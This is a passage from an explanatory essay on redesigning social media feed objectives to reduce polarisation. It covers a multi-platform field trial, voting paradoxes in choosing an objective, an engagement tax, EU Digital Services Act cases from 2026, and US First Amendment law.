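The other two arguments concern changes in what people post, which the trial couldn't produce because its participants were a tiny fraction of each platform's users. Leaving out these changes probably makes the estimate too low, but creators could also learn to satisfy a classifier without becoming any more constructive. Add News would reward only the outlets on its list. The team has collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants and plans further papers, which could at least show whether people with redesigned feeds posted less hostile material themselves.

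The team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The effects may well last as long as the feed does, unlike those of a single conversation with a chatbot. But the results don't show that the effects compound, and the team hasn't reported surveying participants after they returned to their usual feeds.

Some members of the team have since built MySky, a feed for Bluesky with separate sliders for how engaging and how constructive posts should be. It has more than 60,000 daily users, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). MySky shows that people will use such a feed voluntarily. But because its users chose it, comparing them with other Bluesky users wouldn't reveal its effect on polarisation.

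### Is the effect too small to matter?

Cunningham (2023) compared effects of less than 0.03 SD in Meta's 2020 experiments with a nationwide rise in affective polarisation of 1.1 SD. The average effect of the five feeds would undo about one fortieth of that rise. He also argued that Meta's experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarisation, and this field trial has the same limitation.

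The team answers that the effect is similar to those of earlier experiments, including the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. This comparison overstates the effect, which is probably less than one degree on the measure Piccardi and colleagues used. They measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap, and roughly half of it seems to come from people cooling towards their own side.

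A reduction this small is still worth having if the platform loses almost nothing by making the change, but it is a weak reason to accept a substantial loss.

### What each platform would gain or lose

On X, Downrank Toxic increased desktop time by 0.48 minutes a day, about 16%, and didn't significantly worsen people's experience. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that participants found the new feeds a relief. The team says it doesn't know the reason, and Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%, which doesn't fit Stafford's explanation well. X has rebuilt its ranker since the trial, so the same change might not increase time there today.

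Facebook would face a harder choice, because Downrank Toxic and Add News each reduced its desktop time by about 7%, and Add News also worsened reported experience by 0.068 SD. Polarisation fell by 0.042 SD with Downrank Toxic and 0.044 SD with Add News, but only when the feeds changed on all three platforms at once. If Facebook changed its feed alone, it might achieve much less. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the average reduction was 0.015 SD and not statistically significant.

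## Who chooses the objective and what would make platforms change it

Every objective that could replace engagement favours some values over others. Bridging favours compromise, and demoting hostile posts puts civility ahead of bluntness. Ranking by stated values puts each user's own priorities ahead of common ground. Keeping the present ranker is also a choice, because it favours whatever people react to.

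### Four possible choosers

Platforms' owners currently choose the objective. They know their systems, and they can change a ranking weight quickly and measure the result. But they earn money from engagement, and users can't vote them out. An owner's politics may also influence the choice. An experiment found that X's ranker moved some users towards conservative positions, but it couldn't show whether anyone at X had intended this.

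Owners also decide who goes without a safeguard while they test it. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Control groups are the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, which is a reason to have outsiders review such tests.

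Each user could choose their own objective instead, so nobody would have to impose one on everyone. But few people use even simple controls, and one person's choice affects others. If Ben asks for more insults about conservationists, people will write more of them, and Ana may see some in her own feed.

A citizens' assembly could also choose the objective. Organisers would select members by lot to match the population in age, region and other traits. The members would hear from engineers, researchers and users, then recommend an objective. Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, has argued for such assemblies. Meta has consulted thousands of people in this way about bullying in virtual reality, though it didn't have to follow their advice.

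Assembly members have no revenue to protect and more time to think than people answering a survey. But an assembly of 150 would include only about six members of a minority that makes up 4% of the population, and a platform with users in a hundred countries would struggle to represent them all. Engineers also change weights much more often than an assembly could meet, so the assembly would have to set goals and leave the weights to the engineers.

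Legislators can bind every platform at once, and voters can replace those legislators. But a government with the power to decide which posts rank highest could use that power against its critics. It would be safer for the law to require measurements and a choice of feeds, and for an assembly to recommend the default feed.

### Why a vote may not settle it

Suppose a platform asks its users to rank three objectives, and they fall into three groups.

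| Group | Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want entertainment | 40% | Engagement | Stated values | Bridging |
| People who want control | 35% | Stated values | Bridging | Engagement |
| People worried about division | 25% | Bridging | Engagement | Stated values |

The third group puts stated values last because it fears echo chambers.

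Users prefer engagement to stated values by 65% to 35%, stated values to bridging by 75% to 25%, and bridging to engagement by 60% to 40%. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever objective the platform adopts, most users would prefer one of the others.

If the platform first holds a vote between two of the objectives, then a second between the winner and the third, the third objective wins. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the result. Engagement would win a count of first choices, with 40%. If a first choice earned two points and a second choice one, stated values would win with 110 points per 100 users, against 105 for engagement and 85 for bridging.

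The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond these particular methods. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
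- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

There would be no circle if the third group put stated values second, because stated values would then beat bridging by 75% to 25% and engagement by 60% to 40%. Discussion can help prevent circles if it brings people to agree on what the choice is mainly about, even if they still disagree about the answer. But a platform can't assume this will happen, so it should publish its voting method in advance and the full rankings afterwards.

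### The case for productive conflict

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to treating consensus as the goal of politics. In *Agonistics* (2013) and earlier books, she argues that some conflicts over how to organise society have no rational solution, and that any consensus excludes someone. She also thinks that people without a legitimate outlet for conflict may turn to more dangerous ones. She wants to turn antagonism, in which opponents are enemies to destroy, into agonism, in which they fight hard but accept each other's right to take part.

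From this point of view, calming a feed may protect the powerful, because people who want change often have more to be angry about. Suppose 100 posts demand the closure of a mine that has poisoned a river, and 100 posts defend it. Thirty of the posts against the mine are hostile, compared with 10 of the posts defending it. If a perfect classifier hides every hostile post, readers see 70 posts against the mine and 90 for it. The opponents' share of visible posts falls from 50% to 44%, even though the same rule applies to both sides.

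Designers can reply that they target hostility, not disagreement. Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies partly supports this reply, since a post that calls for violence against opponents treats them as enemies. A platform can demote such posts and still host a fierce argument about the mine.

The reply is weaker for some of the designs researchers have tested. The classifier in the X experiment treats opposition to bipartisan cooperation as a sign of hostility, and the redesigned Bluesky feed showed less politics as well as less toxicity. The reply fails most clearly for bridging, because disagreement alone lowers a post's ranking, however polite the post is.

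A platform could check how much a redesign affects disagreement by comparing the reach of equally civil posts for and against the status quo, before and after the change. It could also track whether people still join campaigns and contact their representatives. Trials so far have mostly measured how people feel about their opponents, which doesn't show whether a redesign has weakened anyone's cause.

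### What a platform loses by changing alone

Even owners who want a less hostile feed may not adopt one, because the losses fall on them while much of the benefit goes to other people. In the field trial, some of the redesigned feeds cut desktop time on Facebook by about 7%.

Suppose two rival platforms each earn 100 with engagement rankers. If only one redesigns its feed, some of its users move to the other, so it earns 90 and its rival earns 106. If both redesign, each earns 96. Each platform therefore earns more by keeping its engagement ranker, whatever its rival does. A law requiring both to redesign would reduce the cost of a redesign from 10 to 4 for each platform, but the companies would still have a reason to oppose it.

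Advertising can make the problem worse. Germano and colleagues cite a model in which ad-funded platforms profit from content that harms users, because such content goes together with more time on the platform. Advertisers who dislike misinformation or extreme content could counter this incentive. But Germano and colleagues argue that as long as a platform values engagement, it will give likes and shares more weight than would be best for the public.

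Short tests also favour engagement. Suppose a redesign cuts each user's activity by 2% immediately but reduces the share of users who quit each month from 1.0% to 0.8%. Total activity would catch up with the old feed's after about ten months. A two-week test would show a loss of nearly 2%, and the company would probably drop the redesign.

### A tax on likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose changing this incentive with an "engagement tax". The platform would pay a fixed amount τ for every highlight, their term for a like or share. Its objective would become

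clicks + highlights − τ × highlights

The platform controls η, the extra weight that highlights get in the ranking. A higher η brings more highlights and therefore a higher tax bill. The platform will stop raising η once the extra engagement is worth less than the extra tax.

In the invented example below, a high η brings more highlights but puts off some readers, who click less. The last three columns show what the platform gains, counting each click as 1.

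| η | Clicks | Highlights | No tax | Tax of 0.5 | Tax of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,010 | 1,004 |
| 20 | 990 | 50 | 1,040 | 1,015 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 970 | 80 | 1,050 | 1,010 | 986 |

The platform's best choice of η is 100 without a tax, 20 with a tax of 0.5, and 0 with a tax of 0.8.

The gradual response depends on the fall in clicks. If clicks stayed at 1,000, the platform would gain 1,000 + (1 − τ) × highlights. It would choose the highest η until the tax exceeded the full value of a highlight, so a small tax would raise revenue without changing the feed.

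The main advantage of the tax is that a government wouldn't have to judge any post or dictate how the ranker works. But a tax on all highlights would also cover sport and entertainment, where extra weight on likes and shares may do no harm. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest taxing only some subjects, such as politics and health, or charging more for the reactions most closely linked to polarisation, though someone would then have to classify the posts or the reactions.

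They also warn that a platform might make up for a lower η with more personalisation, which increases polarisation in their model, so regulators might have to limit both. A platform could also switch to rewarding viewing time, which a tax on likes and shares wouldn't cover.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a ranking objective. Four articles of the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, directly concern ranking. Three of them apply only to platforms formally designated as "very large", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

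| Article | Platforms | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | Explain the main ranking criteria and their relative importance in plain language. If there are several feeds, let users switch easily at any time. |
| 34 | Very large | Assess risks from their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Consider how the recommender's design affects them. |
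| 35 | Very large | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. |
| 38 | Very large | Offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. |

A platform could meet the first part of Article 27 by explaining that it ranks posts mainly by predicted replies, without changing how it ranks them. Regulators can demand more under Article 40, including an explanation of how a very large platform designs and tests its recommender.

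Article 38 restricts profiling but not ranking by engagement. A newest-first feed satisfies it, but it seems that a single list of the day's most-discussed posts, shown to everyone, would too. Such a list could be more hostile than a personalised feed.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to regulating the objective. The risks they cover include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. Hostility between political groups could fall under civic discourse, but neither article mentions it or specifies how to measure it.

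Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that platforms must assess how their recommenders can lead a user from one video to a harmful sequence, and whether their safeguards interrupt it. The same test would work for hostility. A platform could measure how the hostile share of a feed changes after a user replies to one insult, then repeat the measurement with a safeguard switched on.

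### The European cases of 2026

Regulators began applying these articles to ranking in earnest in 2026, though the cases below are either open investigations or preliminary findings.

In January the European Commission extended an existing investigation of X to cover how the company manages risks from its recommender (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extended investigation covers the effects of X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

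In May 2026, Ireland's media regulator began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram make it hard to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, or manipulate people out of choosing one (Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026)). The case could make that kind of feed easier to find, but it doesn't concern what the main feed maximises.

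The Commission went further in July, when it preliminarily found that the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, including their personalised recommenders, broke the Act. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but considers the legal basis contestable. The phrase does not specify how much less would be enough.

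The finding against TikTok on 6 November is the most specific. Martin reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules but could do harm when seen repeatedly, such as videos about sadness or body image. They analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and other experts, and one official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, but this also makes the work hard for outsiders to check.

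The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. It concluded that TikTok's existing safeguards don't work. For example, pressing "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. TikTok can still contest the findings, but if the Commission confirms them, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

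A platform can measure the wrong thing when it assesses its own risks, as TikTok did in its risk report. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that break no rules, so, as Isola points out, the number removed doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also counted how many people used its tools, but didn't measure whether the tools changed what they saw.

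This case is about mental health. Its remedy might do less to reduce hostility, because the simulated Twitter feed based on users' stated preferences mainly removed attacks on their own side.

In September, the Commission proposed a further law, the KIDS Act, which isn't yet in force. Officials told reporters that it would ban platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Act's design rules would apply unless a platform had established that a user was over 18, so they could also affect adults who hadn't gone through an age check.

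A platform could comply with a rule against ranking by engagement alone by adding a prediction of users' survey answers that made up 1% of each post's score, but the order of posts would hardly change. Regulators would have to set a minimum influence for the other signals or test the resulting feed.

### Free speech and American law

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what governments can require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate and arrange posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state can't interfere to achieve its preferred balance of views. A law ordering platforms to adopt bridging would probably fail for this reason.

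The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. A pure engagement ranker might therefore have less legal protection than one that deliberately promotes civility, and a state might find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require ranking that promotes civility.

A 2024 California law, SB 976, bars platforms from showing a known minor a feed based on that minor's data unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while a legal challenge continued, but blocked a provision on like counts. New York passed a similar law on feeds in 2024. Neither law requires platforms to measure hostility. Both restrict personalisation whatever its objective, so a newest-first feed of followed accounts complies, but a ranker using a teenager's stated values probably wouldn't.

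An engagement tax that covered only politics would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down Arkansas's sales tax on a general-interest magazine because the state exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines. Officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether to tax it, and a tax on political engagement would require officials to examine posts in the same way.

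Lawsuits could pressure platforms without a new law. A federal statute, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which concerned the death of a ten-year-old girl, a federal appeals court held that this protection didn't cover TikTok's recommendations, because they were its own speech. Other appeals courts have interpreted the protection more broadly. Even under the narrower interpretation, a plaintiff would have to connect an injury to particular recommendations, which would be very difficult when the harm is a gradual rise in hostility between groups.
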